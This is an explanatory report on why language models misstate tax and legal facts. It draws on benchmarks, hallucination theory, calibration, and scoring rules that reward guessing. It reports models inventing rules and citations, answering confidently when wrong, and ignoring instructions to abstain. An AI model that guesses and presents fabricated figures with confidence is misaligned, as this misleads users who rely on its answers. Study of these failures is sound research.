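| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.96% | 77.64% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.72% | 68.7% |
| Inkling | 75.31% | 43.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.36% | 73.09% |
| Grok 4.6 | 71.10% | 70.79% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Inkling are less than one point apart on TaxEval but 34 points apart on Tax Agent Bench, so TaxEval is not much help in judging which new model is better.

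It is less clear why scores stall in the 70s. Vals AI says that the hardest questions require long calculations, a judgement about which laws and figures apply, or recent data. Questions on updates and current affairs make up 15.9% of the test. Some reference answers may also be wrong, although tax experts wrote and double-checked them. The sample question that Vals AI publishes seems to have a wrong reference answer.

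In the question, a married couple has $300,000 of income in 2023 before investments, $20,000 of taxable interest and a $40,000 profit on a work of art, and the task is to calculate the tax on their investment income. Vals AI gives $18,280 as the correct answer, made up of 24% of the interest ($4,800), 28% of the profit ($11,200) and a 3.8% surtax on both ($2,280). But 28% is the maximum federal rate for profits on collectibles, and people in a lower bracket pay their ordinary rate. The couple's income stays within the 24% bracket, which ran to $364,200 that year, so the tax on the profit should be $9,600, for a total of $16,680. A model that applied this rule correctly would lose the point. It is unclear from one faulty answer how many others there are, but enough of them would keep every model's score below 100%.

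### Questions from consumers

Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, reports in *Artificial Authority* (2026) that popular models made mistakes 57% of the time on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. This figure drew the most press attention in September 2026. The company tested 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and ran each question five times. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 57% is an average for 17 of the models, excluding one retired model.

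| Group | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Easiest questions, all models | 46% |
| Hardest questions, all models | 88% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |

Some of the errors could have cost users a lot of money. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report based on Financial Times coverage, says Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule in a way that could have left a user with a £17,500 tax charge. In another case, a model invented a rule that people can stop repaying student loans if they move abroad.

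More than half of the failures, however, were omissions. Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall reports that 37.1% of the failed answers were incomplete in some general way, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%. "Wrong 57% of the time" is therefore a misleading summary. Saturn also benefits if people conclude that general chatbots are unsafe for financial advice, which is a reason to examine its strict standard closely.

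### The IRS chatbots

*IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) covers a government audit of a chatbot that is not a language model, so the chatbot's failures are no evidence of how often language models are wrong. The IRS uses the chatbot to help people who owe tax or have not filed. The original audit report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), is by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector that audits the IRS. IRS officials told the auditors that the chatbot gives preprogrammed responses on set topics and does not use generative AI, although the trade publication Accounting Today tagged Cohn's article "Artificial Intelligence".

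The auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found responses that needed improvement in 29 of them (14%). Some led to broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to complete it. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. When they typed "Debit Card", it showed the opening menu again, and for some other terms it displayed programming code. Users can usually see that something has gone wrong in these cases, but a language model that lacks the relevant fact may still produce a fluent answer.

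Another TIGTA audit gives a rough idea of how well people answer tax questions. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that inspectors visited IRS walk-in offices and asked staff one of three general tax questions. On 20 visits, staff wrongly answered a question about how to recover a share of a joint refund that the government had applied to a spouse's old tax debt. Human advice should therefore not be assumed to be perfectly accurate, but nobody put the same questions to a model under the same conditions, so the audit cannot show whether a taxpayer would do better with a chatbot.

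### Omissions, false statements and missing answers

Suppose a user asks whether a $25,000 gift to a daughter in 2026 requires a gift tax return, and a strict test passes only answers that correctly state the annual exclusion, whether a return is required, and the filing deadline. One model gets the first two right but omits the deadline. Another says the exclusion is $25,000 and no return is necessary. A third says it cannot confirm the 2026 figure and refers the user to the IRS. All three fail the test, but only the second gives false information.

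Saturn's breakdown of the failures allows a rough estimate of how many answers contained a false statement. Invented rules and outdated guidance together made up 8.4% of failures, or about 5% of all answers. Omissions made up 55.5% of failures, and the remaining 36.1% fell into categories that Randall does not list. If every failure in those unlisted categories involved a false statement and none of the omissions did, about 25% of all answers would contain one. The true figure is probably between 5% and 25%, well below the 57% in the headlines.

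Tax Agent Bench also gives a missing answer the same score, zero, as a confident answer that names the wrong section of the tax code. GPT-5.6 Terra ran out of time on 18 of the 193 questions and scored zero on each. It averaged 71.9% on the questions it finished and 65.2% overall. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and had the lowest All-Pass rate, 20.7%. Vals AI considers this consistent with leaving out required points, not with getting them wrong.

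The scoring may also miss some false statements, because the formula deducts nothing for a mistake that no check covers. Such mistakes could easily occur in Claude Opus 5's answers, which average 2,757 words, compared with 601 for the experts' reference answers.

Dahl and colleagues, by contrast, left abstentions out of their error rates. They say that abstentions were generally rare, but excluding them could matter for particular questions. When they asked GPT 3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its error rate was 0% with no examples in the prompt and 100% with three. The model may have declined nearly every time when it had no examples. If so, the 0% rate describes only a handful of answers.

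The headline scores in these tests treat a wrong answer the same whether or not it includes a warning, so they don't measure how often models are confidently wrong. Randall says that Saturn's wrong answers were as fluent and authoritative in tone as its correct ones, but gives no count. A benchmark that takes points off for wrong answers but not for abstentions would at least separate the second model in the gift tax example from the third.

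## Why models get rare and changing legal facts wrong

Models get rare legal facts and changing ones wrong for different reasons. A town's tax threshold may appear in a single document, while the federal gift tax exclusion appears in thousands of documents that give different amounts for different years. The most developed theory concerns rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a pretrained model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

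### Judging statements and generating them

The argument starts with a task that seems easier than writing, which is deciding whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements about tax thresholds. Half come from the training text, which is assumed to be true, and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible false statements, count a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/E and as false otherwise. The model's sorting errors then set a minimum for its writing errors:

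err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, m is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The factor of 2 comes from how the pile is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the pile. If the model wrongly accepts one, it must generate that statement with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the statement's share of the pile. Wrongly rejecting true statements also leads to false output, though less directly. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, most of that probability must go to false ones.

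Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gives too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the average −log p that training minimises. Further training therefore tends to close the gap.

### The singleton bound

Telling right answers from wrong ones can be easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. A threshold set by a town council may follow no pattern, so a model can't infer it from the thresholds of neighbouring towns. The theory treats such facts as arbitrary, meaning that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of other questions. If the training text never answers a question, no algorithm can tell the right answer from the wrong ones except by luck.

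Nobody can count the facts that a text leaves out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they would come up. If many facts in a sample appear exactly once, a larger sample would probably contain many new ones. The singleton rate, loosely the share of facts that appear exactly once, turns this idea into a number. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

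| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Share of the model's responses that are wrong, when questions come up as often as they do in the training text |
| N | Number of training examples, each consisting of a question and a response |
| sr | Singleton rate: the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N |
| E | Smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question |
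| δ | Miscalibration, as above |

In the theorem, the singleton rate is the number of facts mentioned exactly once divided by the total number of mentions. Suppose the training text mentions 1,000 local tax thresholds, 200 of them exactly once. The other 800 each appear at least twice, so there are at least 1,800 mentions and the singleton rate is at most 200/1,800, or about 11%. A rate of 20% would require exactly 1,000 mentions, which could happen if 1,000 thresholds exist and the text mentions 200 of them once, 400 twice and 400 never.

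The 11% is an estimate of how often more text of the same kind would mention a threshold missing from the list of 200. The model has to guess when asked about those missing thresholds. The theorem does not predict errors on the 200 listed thresholds, since a model could memorise all of them.

With only 1,800 examples, the third term is about 1.9, so the bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million examples, the term is still 0.12, slightly more than the singleton rate, so the bound is still negative. With 100 million examples in the same proportions, the term falls to 0.015. If each threshold has 999 possible wrong amounts, the second term is 0.002, and a perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 9.5% of the time. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also proves that this lower bound is close to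 the best possible, because an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate.

### How far the premises hold

The bound assumes error-free training text. Real text contains mistakes that a model can also learn, so the bound is conservative. It also assumes that facts are arbitrary, which is more doubtful for tax law. For a model trained up to August 2025, the training text made $19,000 and $20,000 plausible values for the 2026 gift tax exclusion and $14,300 very unlikely. It may not narrow down a village's tax rate in the same way.

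Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the paper that introduced the bound, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. This assumption leaves almost no chance that a model will state a truth it has not seen. Uzunoglu and colleagues change it by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but does not settle. If a statement on the frontier has a probability γ of being true, the model produces γ/(1−γ) true statements for each false one. That is one true statement for every false one when γ is 50%, and one for every nine when γ is 10%. When they trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, the models gave more correct new answers if the data contained more facts that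 appeared only once. For amounts that follow a formula, the singleton rate therefore overstates the errors.

In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucinations rose roughly in line with the share of singletons, the facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucinations. This fits the theorem, which allows a model to make fewer errors if it is less well calibrated (a larger δ).

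The bound still applies to a calibrated model that can say "I don't know". If the training text includes such answers, the model would abstain about as often as the text does and guess in the remaining cases. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer avoids these errors, but it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable. A database of known answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

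Fine-tuning removes the guarantee for a similar reason. The argument for a small δ applies to pretraining, and later training can optimise for other goals. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain or teach it a threshold it lacked, but it may also make the model less accurate on other facts. Many models still guess, partly because common tests reward guessing.

The proof assumes that the model's output is independent of any correct answer missing from the training examples. Retrieval breaks that assumption when a search tool gives the model the town's current rate schedule. The output can then depend on the answer, so the singleton rate no longer sets a minimum error rate. Errors can still come from a bad search or a misread document.

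*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Its first proof lists all possible models and defines a "true" answer that differs from each model's output on at least one question. This shows that no model can be right under every possible set of facts. But those facts are constructed to contradict the models, so the proof gives little indication of how often a model will misstate a published tax threshold.

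The singleton bound also does not explain every error on well-documented facts. Kalai and colleagues note that publications are usually mentioned many times, so few should be singletons, yet models often invent references. They suggest that a neural network may store such details less well than a database does. Court citations may be similar, since later decisions often repeat them.

For tax law, the theorem's largest gap is that it doesn't account for changes in the law after the training cutoff. It assumes that each question has a fixed answer and that users' questions match those in the training text. A threshold that appears a thousand times in that text has a singleton rate of zero, so the bound predicts no errors. If the legislature changes the threshold the day after the cutoff, the model may get it wrong every time.

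### Rare facts in larger models

Experiments confirm that models recall common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, at six stages of pretraining and found that how often a fact appeared in that text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. The relationship emerged early and grew stronger as training continued.

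In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow subjects with fewer than 50. For the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. In the middle of the range, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the model families, models scored about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many publications.

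One explanation is that the signal for a rare fact can be hard to distinguish from noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the internal patterns for different facts overlap, and retrieving one fact also weakly activates others. This interference shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would halve it. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal. A rarely mentioned tax threshold would therefore have a weak signal among many similar ones, and a larger model would have less noise. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

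Larger models are much less likely to fail completely when recalling rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts about which sources give differing accounts. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, failed to recall any verified answer 81% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the version with 397 billion. The three strongest models failed only 2–3% of the time. However, the 397-billion model recalled all the documented answers for only 32% of questions. Partial recall is a particular problem in law, where a model may remember the general rule but not the exception. Local tax thresholds may also be rarer than the facts in this test, so models may fail to recall them more often.

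*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in the strongest models is retrieving facts, not storing them. These models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones without reasoning first. This is compatible with the signal-and-noise account, since a fact may be stored too faintly to retrieve reliably. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model lacks the right figure.

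### Old law and new law

Even a model trained shortly after a rule changes may have seen the old figure far more often than the new one, because old pages stay online and little has been written about the new rule. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found signs of this in medicine, where models often gave outdated answers. The paper offers a possible explanation, which is that OLMo's training text mentioned older studies more often than newer ones.

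If a law changes after a model's training cutoff, the model has seen only the old rule. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 questions about changes in German statutes, including the Income Tax Act. A language model drafted the questions and legal experts checked them. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but from January 2025 an email was enough.

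Without outside information, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of 115 questions about legal changes after the cutoff. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing could explain this score. None of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. The prompt told the model to use a fixed refusal sentence if it lacked information, but it never did. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and was right on 24% of the questions. Both models are now old, but newer models without a search tool also lack information about changes after their cutoff.

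Models can also apply a new law where an old one governs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, studied Chinese court cases from after the Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021. Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events took place, so a 2023 judgment may depend on a statute from before 2021. They gave nine models the facts and claims of each case and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court cited. The score is the percentage of all provisions chosen by either the model or the court that both chose in the same version. Every model scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors involved citing the Civil Code where an earlier law applied.

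When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute, the models answered correctly 88–100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies. Their scores on general reasoning tests had little relation to their scores on the cases. Hints about the timing rules helped much more, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. The models' main difficulty was therefore in using the date in the facts to choose the version.

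The German questions give weaker evidence of a preference for new law. On questions that required a version of the law that had since been replaced, ChatGPT-5.2 answered 50% correctly from memory and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 35% correctly. But Prior and colleagues found only slightly better results for more recent events, and the difference was statistically significant only when the models searched the web. Together, the studies show that models often fail to match the version of the law to the date, but not that they consistently prefer old or new law. For example, a model could apply the 2026 gift tax exclusion to a 2022 gift, or the reverse.

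Models can give an outdated fact even when they have also been given the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), models received an updated fact together with either its outdated version or an unrelated statement. They made more errors with the outdated version, and whenever it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the old value.

### The right figure for the wrong state

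Models can confuse jurisdictions as well as years. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested this with 153 questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The questions covered three income limits in each of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered each question twice, with no search tools and little or no reasoning.

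Both models got the limits for pregnant women and infants right in 48–68% of responses, but got the limit for parents right in only 21–28%. On 25 of the 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times it was asked, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For example, when asked about infants in New Mexico, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit, 405% of the federal poverty level.

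A wrong answer that matches another state's limit doesn't prove that the model confused the two states. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's own limit in 2018. Feng checked for each state's earlier figures and other ways of reporting them, which reduced the counts of confusions from 47 and 37 to 25 and 10. The strictest check reduced them to 15 and 8. Some of the remaining matches could still be coincidences, since many states share the same limits.

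It is also unclear why the models chose particular states. One hypothesis is that models replace less prominent facts with better-known ones. Feng tested whether limits that a model correctly gave for their own state tended to reappear as wrong answers for other states, but found no significant effect. Only 35 states had a limit that no other state shared, so the test could have missed a real effect.

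Similar wording can also cause legal search tools to return the wrong law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, two commercial research tools, often cited provisions that shared keywords with the question but belonged to another area of law. In some cases they returned employment discrimination statutes for questions about unemployment insurance.

### Rules spread over several provisions

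A model may be able to reproduce every sentence of a rule and still be unable to state the rule, because no single document contains it. The gift tax exclusion, which depends on two sections of the tax code, is a mild example. If a rule depends on four provisions and a model reproduces each one correctly 90% of the time, it will get all four right only about 66% of the time if the errors are independent.

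One question by Prior and colleagues concerns an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020, causing a loss of €1.2 million. The answer draws on several sections of the German Commercial Code, on the duty to have an audit, how to carry it out, the auditor's opinion and the auditor's liability. The version in force in 2020 capped liability at €1 million. The current cap for such a company is €1.5 million, so a model that combined all the sections correctly but used today's cap would wrongly put liability at the full €1.2 million.

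Answering from memory, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 35% of questions about a single old provision and 26% of those involving several. ChatGPT-5.2's share fell from 50% to 43%. Fewer answers had fully correct reasoning, with the share falling from 12% to 5% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 4% to zero for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the declines in the study were not statistically significant.

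Amendments create a related problem because they are often written as instructions, such as "replace the second sentence", that someone has to apply to the previous text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right new text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. So a model trained on a statute and all its amendments may still be unable to reproduce the current law.

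### False statements in the training text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting false sentences as well as true ones. If several websites copy the same mistaken deadline from a popular tax guide, the model can recall the mistake more easily. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers are probably less likely to notice an obscure mistake about a state's filing rules.

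Material written by experts also contains mistakes. The public sample question in Vals AI's TaxEval, for example, appears to give the wrong tax on the sale of an artwork, and it could end up in a model's training text. It is harder to establish how much false legal text contributes to wrong answers than to establish the effect of outdated law, because many of the sentences behind an outdated answer were true when they were written.

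### Separating recall from reasoning

A model that wrongly answers a question about a real statute may have forgotten the statute or misapplied it, and a model that answers correctly may have memorised the result. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme avoided both problems by inventing statutes. They wrote a program that generated definitions from made-up words and numbered them like real legislation. A provision might state that every "parkinse" is a "rolang". The prompt contained the whole statute and one fact, and asked whether a particular subsection applied.

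The program could vary how many branches each definition had and how many layers separated the fact from the conclusion. Every step had the same form, "if A, then B", so the statutes were much simpler than many sections of the tax code. GPT-3 still struggled with them, even though it had the complete text, so its failures could not come from missing legal facts. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) notes in its summary of the work that GPT-3 already had some knowledge of the real US Code, but this was no help with an invented statute. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so this result does not show how well current models reason about statutes.

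Later experiments gave models the text of real laws to test their reasoning separately from their recall. When Prior and colleagues supplied provisions filtered by date, ChatGPT-5.1's score on the post-cutoff questions rose from 40% to 83%, so missing or outdated knowledge had caused most of its wrong outcomes. Even then, only 46–50% of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. The models failed differently in the Chinese cases, where they could identify the versions of the law and state the timing rules but did not apply them to the facts.

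## Why wrong answers are given with confidence

A gap in a model's knowledge does not have to produce a confident error. A model that lacks the 2027 gift tax exclusion amount could output a statement that it doesn't have the figure, and the user would look it up. Whether the model responds this way depends largely on the training that follows pretraining and on which answers developers reward.

### Three meanings of confidence

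"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer, the certainty it states when asked, or the tone of its prose. A model can be confident in one of these senses but not in another.

In the earlier gift tax example, the model gave the token "19" a probability of about 82%, but chatbot users normally don't see this number. The probability also applies only to an exact string of tokens, so "$19,000" and "nineteen thousand dollars" split the probability of the same answer.

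When a user asks "How sure are you?" and the model replies "95%", it generates that figure token by token, just as it generated the answer. Nothing in this process ties the figure to the probability the model assigned to its answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated certainty was a weak guide to whether a model was right, though others found that fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt made it a better one.

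The confident tone probably comes mostly from the training text. Tax guides and official notices state figures without hedging, so a model is most likely to answer the same way, whether or not its figure is right.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn. The spread suggests that no single date had a high probability, yet each reply was just a date, with no expression of doubt.

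### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is a made-up model that answers 100 tax questions and states a certainty each time:

| Stated certainty | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
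| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 points

Comparing the overall averages gives a smaller gap of 8 points, between 74% certainty and 66% accuracy, because the model's underconfidence in the last group cancels some of its overconfidence in the others. The first row matters most for a taxpayer, because 10 of the 34 wrong answers came with a stated certainty of 95%.

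This is a stricter measure than δ, the singleton bound's miscalibration term, which compares totals at a single threshold. A model can have a small δ and still be badly calibrated in the everyday sense.

A well-calibrated model can still make many errors, as PaLM 2's district court citations showed, and its confidence scores may not help users find them. A model that gave 66% confidence to each of the 100 answers above would have a calibration error of zero, but users could not tell from the scores which answers to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written by experts, most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it in mid-2025.

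### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Developers have known for years how to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue in their *Nature* paper that the errors persist partly because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Students have the same reason to guess on an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

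The effect shows up when two OpenAI models take SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. In the third row, where the prompt encouraged GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got roughly 6 more right, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore avoided wrong answers, which an accuracy score does not reward.

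Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a model rates replies to real users out of 10. Under the scoring instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below an answer containing a hallucination.

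The remedy they favour is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for errors. Choose a threshold t, the lowest probability of being right at which a guess should be worthwhile. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t). If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, against +0.6 under plain accuracy. The same answer fares differently at other thresholds:

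| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The new part of the proposal is that a test should state its scoring rule in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric". A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. They want developers to add these rubrics to the main tests, since specialised hallucination tests seldom appear on the leaderboards that companies compete on.

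To see whether scoring would change what developers adopt, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the user gets "I don't know". These are the results when the prompt said nothing about scoring, with the wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

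| Model | Right | Right with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed between 3 and 13 right ones. Most taxpayers would accept that, but a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models because it reduced the number of right answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, a different prompt had the model choose the better of its two answers.

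This shows that judging by accuracy would lead to the wrong choice. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of today's overconfidence comes from such choices, because outsiders can't see which versions the companies rejected or why. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone curious about the gift tax exclusion and someone about to file a return may type the same words, but the second person needs a much higher threshold.

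### Wrong at high certainty

A stated confidence threshold would solve most of the problem if models erred only when they were unsure. Kalai and colleagues' four models did abstain more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But when the prompt set it at 75% or 90%, all four earned negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at the 90% threshold means that fewer than 90% of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only if the model was more than 90% confident. The scores don't show whether the models misjudged their chances or followed the instruction poorly.

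The safeguard also missed many errors. After it filtered out inconsistent answers, 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining answers were wrong, as were 25% of GPT-5's, 29% of Grok 4's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In these cases the model had produced two answers and classed them as consistent, but the first was wrong. A model trained on thousands of documents containing last year's threshold could easily do the same, giving the outdated figure every time with a high probability. SimpleQA tests general knowledge, though, so the percentages don't carry over to tax.

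### A refusal that switches off

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept such as basketball or an unfamiliar name.

When someone asks the model a question, one group of features, active by default, pushes it to reply that it lacks the information. If the question names something the model knows well, a second group, the "known entity" features, suppresses the first, and the model answers. Claude says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, because nothing has suppressed the default refusal.

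The researchers then turned on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Claude answered fairly consistently that he plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but has stored little else about it. The known-entity features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then generates a plausible answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features, Claude declined to name one.

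The same mechanism could produce confident errors about tax law. Section 2503 of the tax code and the phrase "gift tax exclusion" are very familiar from the training text, but the amount for a particular year may not be. The model might still decline to answer a question about an obscure local levy. The riskiest questions would then be about famous provisions whose details the model has not learned. This is only a hypothesis, because Anthropic traced the mechanism for names of people, not statutes.

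*Do I Know This Entity?* broadly supports this account. Using a related method, it found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and used them to make models refuse questions about known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions came from a model without chat training, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

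Neither study gives a complete account. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The interventions also had to be strong to have much effect, and turning on the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and refusals may work differently in newer ones.

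### Questions with no good answer

Some questions call for an abstention however much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets and mixes them with answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues, who work at Meta, sort the reasons for abstaining into six kinds, which apply to tax as follows:

| Reason to abstain | Tax example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will the gift tax exclusion be in 2040? |
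| False premise | Why did Congress abolish the gift tax in 2025? |
| The answer may have changed since training | What is the exclusion for 2027? (asked of a model trained to June 2026) |
| The answer depends on opinion | Is the gift tax fair? |
| The facts are incomplete | A father gave money to three children. How much of it exceeds the exclusion? |
| The request is unclear | What is the limit for gifts? |

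A reply counts as an abstention if it withholds a definite answer, such as by asking for the missing amount or pointing out the false premise. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains on questions that call for it. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, all since replaced. They were good at abstaining when nobody knows the answer, but had trouble with most of the other kinds of question. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how well it abstained, on average. Models that were more accurate on the other questions tended to abstain less when the answer had changed since training, as it would have for a question about a new tax threshold.

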